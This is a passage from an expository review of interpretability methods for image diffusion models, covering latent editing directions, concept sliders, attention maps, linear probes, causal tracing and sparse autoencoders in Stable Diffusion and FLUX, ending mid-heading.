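*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) looked for editing directions in the noisy image xₜ. This is difficult because the ordinary distance between noisy images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. A change to the pixels that alters a person's age can be the same size as one that alters only the noise.

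They measured each change by its effect on the bottleneck instead. If J is now the Jacobian of the bottleneck activation h with respect to x, a small change v to the noisy image changes h by about Jv. The squared length of v under this measure, called the pullback metric, is

‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

Suppose two changes both have length 1 in the noisy image, but one moves the bottleneck activation by 3 and the other by 0.1. Their pullback lengths are 3 and 0.1, so the method ranks the former far higher. A singular value decomposition finds the whole ranked list at once:

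J vᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ

Here vᵢ is a direction in the noisy image, uᵢ is the matching direction in h-space, and λᵢ is how strongly a change along vᵢ affects h-space along uᵢ. Park and colleagues kept the strongest directions, for example the top 50. Their method assumes that straight-line distance is meaningful in h-space. They justified this by Kwon and colleagues' finding that scaling a shift in h-space scales its effect on the image, and adding shifts combines their effects.

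To edit an image, they changed xₜ once, at a single step, and let denoising continue. Adding v directly sometimes made the result noisy, so they used the change that v causes in the network's prediction:

edited x = x + γ · [ε_θ(x + v) − ε_θ(x)]

This changed age, gender, species and texture without training or labels. In Stable Diffusion, the directions also depended on the prompt used to compute them. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the picture more lion-like.

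Directions from one image don't automatically apply to another, because the Jacobian J differs between images. Park and colleagues transferred a direction by converting it to h-space, projecting it onto the other image's leading directions, and converting it back. This worked well at the start of denoising but gave unsatisfactory results when 60% of the noise schedule remained.

They explained the difference by comparing the sets of leading directions for 15 images. The distance between two sets depends on the angles θₖ between the subspaces they span:

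distance = √(Σ θₖ²)

The subspaces were most alike at the first step and became less alike as denoising went on. The early directions changed broad properties such as age and species, while later ones changed details such as facial expression or nose colour. A general-purpose direction is therefore easier to find for a broad property than for a detail.

How much the leading directions changed from step to step also depended on the training data. They stayed more similar in a model trained on aligned celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet. The consistency over time that Kwon and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to their choice of models.

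Park and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), had earlier made global directions by averaging similar ones from individual images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) that this averaging fails for many interesting attributes, and they trained global directions from the start. Their method applies one of K shifts at a random strength, and a second network is trained to predict which shift was applied, and how strongly, from the images before and after. This rewards shifts that are easy to tell apart, which are not necessarily meaningful. On handwritten digits, the system first learned to turn every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, so the researchers added a discriminator to penalise unrealistic images.

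Researchers still disagree about how to measure distance. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a different geometry when the sampler adds fresh noise, because the same noisy image can then lead to a range of pictures instead of one. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) develops another metric for the space of noisy images, which, unlike a GAN's latent space, isn't low-dimensional.

### Directions in text-to-image models

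Single-category models were convenient, but most people use models that can draw almost anything. Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, found directions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 using about 100 unlabelled images of each type, such as faces or cats. They gave the network a learned vector d in place of a prompt and measured how it changed the predicted noise:

Δε = ε_θ(xₜ, d) − ε_θ(xₜ, empty prompt)

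Dalva and Yanardag trained the vectors with a contrastive loss, which made each vector's Δε point in a similar direction on different images and in a different direction from the Δε of other vectors. They trained 100 vectors each for faces and paintings and 50 each for cats and cars, then looked at the results and named the vectors. Learning the face directions took about seven hours.

To apply an edit, Dalva and Yanardag added a multiple of Δε to the ordinary guided prediction, in the same way that guidance applies a prompt. By adding several changes at once, they could combine lipstick with eyeglasses, or edit a cat and a person separately in the same picture. The loss encourages directions to be consistent and distinct, but people still have to decide whether the directions mean anything. Dalva and Yanardag chose the number of directions, 100, in advance, so it isn't evidence of how many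 the model has.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, stored each edit as a small change to the model's weights instead. For a weight matrix W₀, a slider uses

W = W₀ + α · BA

where B and A are narrow matrices and α is the slider's position. This is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W₀ is 1,280 × 1,280, it has about 1.6 million weights, while a change of rank 4 needs only 10,240. A slider doesn't add a fixed vector to the activations. It adds αBA times the layer's input, so the size of the change depends on the image. In the simplest case, rank 1, the layer's output always moves along the same direction, but by different amounts.

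Training an age slider for "person" uses the model's own predictions for "old person" and "young person". With the slider on, the network should predict

prediction for "person" + η · (prediction for "old person" − prediction for "young person")

This could also change race or gender, so Gandikota and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs that named each race they wanted to preserve, and summed the differences. Across 2,500 test images, race or gender changed in 10% with this precaution and 36% without it. Training full matrices instead of low-rank ones gave 19%.

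They compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits images through cross-attention. In SDXL, the age slider raised the CLIP score for the intended change by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and changed the rest of the image less (LPIPS of 0.06 versus 0.15). For rust, the CLIP gains were nearly equal (7.60 and 7.67), but the slider again had the lower LPIPS (0.09 versus 0.25).

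Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures. Gandikota and colleagues used single StyleGAN channels to make before-and-after pictures of changes that are hard to describe, such as a different cheekbone structure. They then trained sliders on these pairs that made the same changes in Stable Diffusion. This shows that a small weight change can give a diffusion model GAN-like control. It is weaker evidence that the diffusion model already had a separate feature for cheekbones, because training could have created the control.

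### Transformers without a bottleneck

Diffusion transformers have no U-Net bottleneck, and Park and colleagues left open whether distances in a transformer would behave as they do in h-space. FLUX raises a further problem because its text and image representations both change as they pass through the network, whereas Stable Diffusion feeds information from a fixed text representation into the image representation.

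Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, edited the outputs of FLUX's attention layers. At each layer they computed one output with the original prompt, one with an editing prompt such as "eyeglasses", and one with an empty prompt. The empty-prompt output serves as an estimate of what the layer represents about the image without help from words. They removed from the eyeglasses output whatever it shares with the empty-prompt output:

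e′ = e − (e·n / ‖n‖²) n

edited output = original output + λ · e′

where e is the eyeglasses output and n is the empty-prompt output. If e were (3, 4) and n were (1, 0), e′ would be (0, 4). To keep the edit local, they also used attention between the editing prompt and the image positions to make a mask, and left positions with low attention unchanged. For broad changes such as a comic-book style, they edited a summary vector of the whole prompt, which FLUX uses to scale and shift features before attention.

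FluxSpace needs no training, and in Dalva and colleagues' examples, it added glasses or changed age while keeping the person recognisable. But e′ depends on the image, the layer and the step, so the method doesn't produce a list of reusable directions the way PCA does. Each edit also needs its own prompt, strength and starting step.

Much of the later work has developed sliders rather than searching for an equivalent of h-space in transformers. *Text Slider* (2025) uses LoRA for gradual control of images and video, while *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and also covers audio. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a small adapter for an image-editing version of FLUX that turns the lights in a scene on or off, depending on the sign of its weight. These methods develop one control at a time, whereas SliderSpace searches for many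 together.

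## What can attention maps and probes reveal about a diffusion model?

Researchers use attention maps and probes to study which part of a picture a word affects and when the layout takes shape. Editing directions don't show either of these. Attention maps display the weights inside attention layers, and probes are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. With both methods, the researcher chooses the word or property first and then looks for it in the network.

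### Reading attention as a map

In a cross-attention layer, each image position gives a weight to the word "dog". Arranged in a grid, these weights form a picture that is brightest where the layer takes in most from that word. Each layer makes several such pictures at every denoising step because it runs several versions of the attention calculation, called heads, in parallel.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into one map per word. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every picture to the size of the image and adds them up:

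D_word(x, y) = Σ A_word(x, y), summed over all layers, heads and denoising steps

To get an outline, they kept the pixels where D was at least a set fraction of its maximum, such as 40%. They then traced the objects by hand in 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had made from ordinary captions, and compared the outlines with the tracings. For 80 common object classes, the mean intersection over union (mIoU) was 64.8%. Marking the whole image scored 20.4%, and a network trained specifically to segment these classes scored 84.0%.

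The maps also showed patterns in the model's mistakes. When a prompt named two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both only 52% of the time, compared with 61% for dissimilar pairs. When the two words' maps overlapped little, at least 71.7% of the images were correct, but when they overlapped heavily, at most 36% were. The overlap may cause the failures or result from them, since in a picture with only a zebra, there is no giraffe for the "giraffe" map to highlight.

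For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the attention map for "rusty" spread across much of the shed. When Tang and colleagues kept all the attention weights fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden too. Since the weights were the same, the change must have come from the value vectors they mix. A map shows how much of a word's value vector reaches each position, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with it.

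DAAM weights all attention heads equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead uses the heads that respond most to the target concept. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from early steps to predict the quality of the finished image, because when a word's map stays scattered, the image often depicts what the word refers to badly.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

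Since Stable Diffusion's text vectors are fixed, researchers can compute the key for a new word and compare it with the image's queries. *BiasMap* (2025) uses one such method, OVAM, to make attention maps for words that are not in the prompt. In FLUX, the text vectors change from layer to layer, so a new word has to go through the same changes, but adding it to the prompt would alter the picture.

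Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this with extra tokens that take in information from the image without altering it. The user supplies a list of words, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a vector. In each of the layers they used, the method then works as follows:

1. FLUX's existing weights for text compute a query, key and value for each concept.
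2. Each concept attends to the image positions and to the other concepts, which gives an output vector o_c.
3. The image positions and prompt tokens attend only to one another, so the picture stays the same.
4. FLUX's existing text weights use o_c to update the concept's vector for the next layer.

The map compares each concept's output with the attention output o_x at each image position:

map = softmax(o_x · o_c)

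The softmax runs over the concepts on the list, and Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps from several layers.

An ordinary attention map compares queries with keys, which determine where information comes from. The output vectors contain the information the layer has gathered. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, comparing outputs gave an mIoU of 71.0%, while comparing queries with keys gave 59.9%. Comparing value vectors, which hold the information before it is gathered, gave only 29.7%, so the gathering matters. When the concepts could attend to one another but not to the image, the score for outputs fell to 34.9%, probably because the vector for "dog" matches the dog's positions well only once it includes information about that particular dog.

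For these tests, Helbling and colleagues added noise to real photographs up to the middle of the noise schedule, then passed them through a fast version of FLUX. The table gives mIoU in per cent. PascalVOC, another set of photographs, has 930 images in the single-class test and 1,449 in the other.

| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, single class | PascalVOC, several classes |
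|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |

DINO is an image network that uses no text, so it can't make separate maps for different words. It still came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. In the single-object tests, the researchers gave each text-based method the name of the object in the image, so these scores measure how well a method locates a known object. The test with several classes is harder because the method must also distinguish between the classes.

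Each concept also had to be a single token, so "Maltese dog" became "dog". *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) used a similar test on the COCO photographs, where only 53 of the 80 object classes had single-token names.

The maps depend on the user's list as well as on the network. Suppose the dot product at some position is 2 for "dog" and 0 for "grass". The softmax gives "dog" a weight of 0.88. Adding "cat" to the list, with a dot product of 1.5, lowers that to 0.57, although the image and the position's vector are unchanged. If nobody listed "bicycle", a position showing a bicycle must divide its weight among dog, cat and grass. *RefAM* (2025) criticises ConceptAttention for needing every relevant concept in advance, and *MAVISEG* (2026), a newer segmentation method for diffusion transformers, also starts from a list. Like InterFaceGAN, these methods miss features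 that nobody named, which is one reason to learn dictionaries of features without a list of words.

A second limitation is that the concept tokens never affect the image. A sharp map for "dog" therefore shows that FLUX's activations contain information matching the word, but not that FLUX uses that information to draw the dog. Ordinary cross-attention weights do affect the image, so researchers can change them and see how the image changes.

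### Editing by copying maps and features

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, did this in Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. They generated an image from a prompt such as "lemon cake", then started again from the same noise with a different kind of cake in the prompt. Normally this gives a completely different composition. To prevent that, they copied the attention weights M from the first run into the second, but kept the new prompt's value vectors V:

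attention output = M_original · V_new

Each position then gives the new word the weight it gave the old one, and the new cake appears in the same place and with the same shape as the old one. When they added a phrase to a prompt, such as "children drawing of", they copied only the weights for the words both prompts shared. They could also multiply one word's weights by a number between −2 and 2, for example to make a ball more or less fluffy.

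Copying the attention weights for too many steps caused errors. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and copied the weights at every step, the picture still showed a bicycle. Copying only during the early steps, when the composition forms, let the later steps adjust the shape. These experiments are good evidence that attention weights help control layout, because the researchers changed the weights themselves.

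A word's attention map is too coarse to determine the whole layout, though. The map for "horse" covers the horse but doesn't necessarily preserve the position of each leg. Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, looked for finer information in Stable Diffusion's decoder, the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid again. They applied principal component analysis to activations from 20 pictures of human-like figures. The coarsest layer mainly separated the figure from the background. At layer 4, legs, torsos and heads each had similar activations across photographs and drawings, and deeper layers contained more fine detail.

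One method for redrawing a photograph with new content runs DDIM in reverse to find starting noise that reproduces the photograph, then copies activations from that reproduction into the new image. In tests, copying only the layer 4 activations lost some structure. Copying those from layers 4 to 11 kept the structure but also brought over colours, such as the red of a T-shirt. Copying only the self-attention weights left the new shapes misaligned with the old ones. Copying the layer 4 activations together with self-attention weights from higher-resolution layers worked best. The activations seem to determine which body part goes where, while the self-attention weights preserve each part's outline.

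### Probing for depth and foreground

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property from an activation a:

predicted depth = w · a + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leave the diffusion model unchanged. The formula is too simple to compute depth from complicated clues, so an accurate probe means depth varies along one direction in the activations. InterFaceGAN applied the same idea to a GAN's latent vectors to find its boundaries for age and smiling.

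In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes to test whether Stable Diffusion v1, which was trained on flat images without depth labels, represents a scene's three-dimensional layout. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept the 617 suitable ones. Two existing vision models labelled the depth and the main foreground object in each image. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at every step, using 246 images, and tested them on the other 371.

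The foreground probe's score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by their combined size. The depth probe's score is its root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. The trained model's scores are averages over the decoder's self-attention layers, while the untrained network's scores are its best results.

| Activations | Foreground (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
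|---|---|---|
| Trained model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The comparison with random weights matters because a probe with hundreds of inputs might find a useful pattern by chance. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the image still looked like noise to a person. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, while the vision model that had supplied the labels couldn't find it in the noisy image. In another, the probe had found the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but the depth-labelling model failed until step 11.

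But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose one entry in an activation tracks depth perfectly, but every later layer multiplies that entry by zero. A probe would predict depth without error, yet changing the entry would have no effect on the picture. To test whether the model uses the information, Chen and colleagues moved the foreground mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe predicted the moved mask. The model then finished the image with the same prompt and starting noise.

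The object usually moved. The median Dice score between the moved mask and the foreground of the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image. Similar changes to the depth representation during only the first three steps gave a median RMSE of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention.

This is strong evidence that the altered activations affect the layout, but weaker evidence that the probe's direction does, because the experiment compared the edited images with unedited ones and not with images edited by equally large changes in other directions. The optimiser that adjusted the activations also rescales each entry separately, so the changes didn't follow the probe's direction exactly. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) applies a stricter test to networks that analyse images instead of generating them. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction,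 using the same kind of subtraction as InterFaceGAN, and then repeats the removal with ten random directions. If removing the probe's direction does much more damage than removing a random one, the network probably relies on that direction.

### Which layers contain which information

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) compared layers by how well a classifier could use their activations to recognise what was in a photograph. For photographs of different cat and dog breeds with very little noise added, accuracy was 70.0% using activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 88.6% using those from the second decoder block. It dropped sharply at the next block. The gap between the bottleneck and the second decoder block was much smaller on Caltech-101, whose categories include elephants and sailing ships. The bottleneck seems to contain enough information about overall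 shape to tell an elephant from a ship, but less of the detail that distinguishes breeds. Later decoder blocks contain more texture.

The best noise level also depended on the task. Breeds were easiest to recognise at step 25 of 1,000, where the image is almost clean, while the Caltech categories were easiest at about step 200. In a diffusion transformer, the middle of the network worked best for breeds, and block 14 matched the U-Net's 88.6%.

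Kim and colleagues' classifier had four convolutional layers and about 40 million weights, so it could combine clues that the diffusion model had never combined. Its accuracy therefore shows that the information is available, but not that "Samoyed" has its own direction. A visualisation can also miss information that is present. When they coloured image positions by the top three principal components, they saw no clear division into objects or parts in the transformer. However, ConceptAttention produced sharp object maps from FLUX, a different transformer. Part of the difference may come from the models, but information about objects can also lie outside the three directions with the most variance.

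### Tracing styles and objects to particular layers

Causal tracing looks for the layers that a model needs to produce something it has learned, such as Van Gogh's style. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran Stable Diffusion three times for each caption. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", which removed the style. The third repeated the second, except that they copied one layer's activations from the normal run at every step. The layer's effect is the change in CLIP similarity to the caption c:

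effect = |CLIP(restored image, c) − CLIP(corrupted image, c)|

In the U-Net, many layers could each restore an attribute on their own, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored little. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored attributes, and only at the last token of the subject's name. Editing that layer's weights removed styles and objects in under a second, but editing the encoder's other self-attention layers did not remove them.

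Only certain models turned out to have this single place. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) couldn't find one in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, another image generator. Their alternative test, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name while the other layers receive the full prompt. If the artist's style disappears from the image, those layers control it.

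SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers. Changing the prompt for three of them, starting at layer 45, removed an artist's style, and five layers starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Across several models, human judges confirmed the intended change 92.6% of the time. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled the identity of "the British Monarch", and layers starting at layer 12 controlled that of "the President of the United States".

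The two results about cross-attention can both be true because the tests measure different things. Causal tracing finds layers that are sufficient to restore a style when the prompt is damaged, while LocoGen finds layers that are necessary for the style even when all the others receive the artist's name. A cross-attention layer can be necessary because it passes the name to the image, while other layers contain the information about the artist's brushwork. LocoGen also tests only neighbouring layers, so it can miss a style controlled by layers far apart. For groups of three in SDXL, it tests 68 of the 54,740 possible combinations.

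*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) extended the search to FLUX and two other transformers. Copyrighted content was concentrated in a few blocks, while knowledge of animals was more spread out. Artistic styles also varied, with Patrick Caulfield's in fewer blocks than Van Gogh's.

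## How do sparse autoencoders split activations into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations, without a list of words or properties to look for. It builds a long list of directions, called the dictionary, so that adding up a few entries approximately rebuilds any activation. Researchers choose how long the dictionary is and how many entries may be active at once, and both choices affect which features they get. They then work out what each entry stands for.

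### Rebuilding one activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a coefficient for every feature from the activation h:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature, and its dot product with the activation measures how strongly that feature is present. The vectors b and b_enc are offsets that the SAE learns along with its other weights. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and any negative coefficient also becomes zero. The decoder adds up the features that remain:

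h′ = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that researchers add or subtract to edit an image. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize the squared error ‖h − h′‖².

For example, a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of four directions might receive an activation with three entries, h = (4, 3, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, its offsets are zero, its encoder and decoder use the same directions, and it keeps two features.

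| Feature | Direction | Coefficient | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| red | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| grass | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| fur | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 4 · (1, 0, 0) + 3 · (0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0). The remaining error is (0, 0, 1), which has a squared length of 1 and consists entirely of "grass".

Most SAEs for image generators follow a method that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues developed for language models, including GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Earlier SAEs discouraged large numbers of active features by penalising the sum of the coefficients, which also made the useful coefficients too small. The newer method uses a TopK rule, which keeps only the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active features directly.

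A drawback of using a fixed k is that a patch of empty sky gets as many features as a crowded street. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found some features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that were active only in certain corners or along the edges, whatever the image showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these features to reduce its error when it can't find k meaningful ones.

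### Measuring what is left over

Explained variance compares the SAE's errors with the errors of a much cruder guess, the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − h′‖² / Σ‖h − average‖²

Both sums run over a large set of activations. If the average activation were zero, the example above would contribute 1 to the upper sum and 4² + 3² + 1² = 26 to the lower one. An SAE that reconstructed every activation equally well would have an explained variance of 1 − 1/26, or 0.96, even if it left out the grass every time.

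A high score doesn't guarantee useful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long dictionary could contain a separate entry for every possible activation. The SAE could then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single feature, but the dictionary would reveal no structure. In a survey of 150 SAEs, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found one with an explained variance of 0.9997 that used only 1.5% of its features.

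### Features that never activate

A feature that never makes it into the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives training no information about how to improve it. Researchers call such features dead. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their features died. They therefore added a second term to the training loss:

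loss = ‖h − h′‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The vector e = h − h′ is the error that the active features leave, and ê is a reconstruction of that error from only the dead features. The constant α is small, typically 1/32. In the example, e was (0, 0, 1), so if "grass" had been dead, this term would have rewarded the SAE for using that feature. Gao and colleagues also initialized each encoder row to point in the matching decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

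The extra term doesn't always help. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical SAEs on many networks. Almost no features died for the language model GPT-2, but 72% died for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced much of the difference in death rates to the average activation.

Suppose one entry of an activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. At the start of training, a feature with an encoder weight of 0.01 for that entry gets a contribution of 10 on every input and is always active, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is dead, meaning it is never active, whatever the other entries are. Subtracting the average activation beforehand removes the problem. For AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features that were dead before training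 began from 98% to under 5%.

In a few layers, many features stayed dead even after this subtraction. The activations there varied mostly along a small number of directions, so features pointing elsewhere never reached the top k. Simon and colleagues solved this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction.

### Four dictionaries for SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' recipe to SDXL Turbo, whose U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. To decide where to train SAEs, they removed each block's contribution in turn and looked at how the images for five prompts changed. The four blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects. In the order they run, these are down.2.1 (before the bottleneck), mid.0 (at the bottleneck), and up.0.0 and up.0.1 (both after it).

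Each block had its own SAE, trained on the 384 million vectors recorded from that block. The same SAE handled all 256 image positions, so a feature has the same direction in a corner as in the centre. Each main dictionary had 5,120 features, four times the number of entries in an activation vector, and none of the features were dead.

To measure how much the reconstructions lost, Surkov and colleagues generated images from 100 random prompts and replaced one block's updates with their reconstructions. The last column gives the LPIPS distance between the original images and those generated with the reconstructions.

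| Block | Explained variance, 5 kept | 10 kept | 20 kept | LPIPS, 20 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.110 |

The SAE for down.2.1 explained the most variance, but replacing that block's updates with reconstructions changed the images the most. Either its updates are larger than those of the other blocks, or the later layers depend on them more. Explained variance therefore doesn't measure how much the part the SAE fails to reconstruct affects the image.

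Keeping 20 features instead of 10 raised explained variance by 5 to 8 percentage points. Enlarging the dictionary from 640 to 5,120 features, with 10 kept, raised it by 7 to 12 points. Surkov and colleagues kept 160 features in their later experiments, which improves the reconstruction but leaves 160 features to interpret at every image position. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was harder to reconstruct. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising. With 5,120 features and 20 kept, these SAEs explained between 45% and 65% of the variance in prompted activations.

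Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs for SDXL Turbo only on activations from images made in a single step. They then used the same SAEs, without retraining, on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on the original SDXL, run for 20 steps. Explained variance remained high at every step.

A high score in SDXL shows that the dictionary can still rebuild the activations, but individual features might have changed their meaning. The edits are more direct evidence that features kept their meanings, because those for tiger stripes, giraffe patterns and beards, learned from SDXL Turbo, had recognisable effects in SDXL.

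### What the four blocks seem to do

When Surkov and colleagues removed the down.2.1 block, the sizes and orientations of objects changed, as did the framing of the scene. Removing up.0.1 eliminated most of the colours and textures. People who make images with SDXL already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. Removing up.0.0 mainly affected local details, and the effect of removing mid.0 was hard to describe.

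The features fit these roles fairly well. Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt, switched off all the features in one block except one, and looked at the resulting image. Features from down.2.1 often produced recognisable things, while features from up.0.1 produced texture-like images. The average CLIP similarity to the word "texture" was 0.20 for images from up.0.1, 0.14 for images from mid.0, and 0.18 for photographs of real textures.

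Strengthening or weakening a feature in up.0.0 or up.0.1 mostly changed the parts of the image where the feature was active. Doing the same in down.2.1 changed the rest of the image almost as much as the active parts, which we would expect if that block controls composition.

Features in mid.0 were often active in clear patterns. One was active on the lower right part of faces, another along the left border of the main object, and another mostly at the edge of the image. But changing them had very subtle effects. The project page *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* suggests that mid.0 assigns "low-level abstract semantics", which is too vague to test.

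The evidence about down.2.1 conflicts. Removing the block changed the whole scene, and several of its features had strong effects when Surkov and colleagues edited images by hand. But they were surprised that the automatic selection in RIEBench, their benchmark for transferring features between pairs of images, rarely chose features from down.2.1. It mostly chose up.0.1 features for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 features for the other edits.

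The benchmark's design may explain this. Both images in a pair start from the same noise and have similar prompts, so they often have a similar composition. The procedure selects features whose activity differs between the two images, without measuring each feature's effect on the picture. A feature that controls the layout could have a large effect and still not be selected, because it is equally active in both images. The procedure rarely selected mid.0 features either, but those also had little effect in the experiments by hand.

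### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature an index number and a direction, but no label for what it represents. The simplest way to label a feature is to look at images in which it is highly active, with a heat map showing where. A label based on a single image can be wrong. For example, in a picture of a sloth at a barbecue, feature 3119 of down.2.1 was active on strings of lights, but the other images in which it was most active suggested that it represents party decorations in general.

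A feature can be named from the images that activate it only if those images have something in common. To test this, Surkov and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between ten images that strongly activated each feature. The average similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 across the four blocks, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. The images for SAE features were therefore more similar than those for neurons, but they still varied a good deal.

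A feature's name can be too broad even when the top images clearly match it. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered all of these cases, even though it also covered many uses of the word that didn't activate the feature. Similarly, a feature active only on wet dogs could get the name "dog" if nobody checked pictures of dry ones.

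Looking at thousands of features by hand takes a long time, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, write captions for the features of down.2.1. For each feature, GPT-4o received some unrelated images, a series of images in which the feature became steadily more active, and the images that activated the feature most. The captions included "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and the less helpful "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The captions were unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

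To test the captions, Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption. On average, the captioned feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images and covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. It was active in 6% of images from random prompts. The captions were clearly informative, but the feature wasn't active at all in 40% of the images from the closest prompts. Some captions may have been wrong or imprecise, and SDXL Turbo may not have drawn what some prompts asked for.

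Tinaz and colleagues object to using language models to name features. These models make mistakes in counting and spatial relations, sometimes describe objects that aren't there, and can give different answers when the instructions change. They are also expensive to run, so each name is based on only a few dozen images.

Their alternative resembles Bau and colleagues' method for GANs. They generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to outline and label the objects. If a feature's active region overlapped an object's outline with an IoU above 0.5, they added the object's name to a list for that feature. Bau and colleagues' threshold was a tenth of this.

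Outlines work well for plates, hats and buildings, but no object's outline matches a property of the whole image. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active almost uniformly across an image and might represent its style or mood. They chose their "cartoon" feature partly by looking at its top images. The lists can also give two features the same name when they represent different things. Several features were often active on the same bowl of food, and the researchers suggest that one might represent "food" and another "round".

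Xu and colleagues let users search for features by text instead of giving each feature a written name. For each feature, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image, and average the patches' vectors from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. A user can then type "red dress" and get the feature whose average is closest to the phrase's vector. Because this may find a feature for dresses of any colour, they also try subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching. The method misses rare features because it only includes those that are active in at least 64 images of their collection.

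### FLUX, and a dictionary of actual activations

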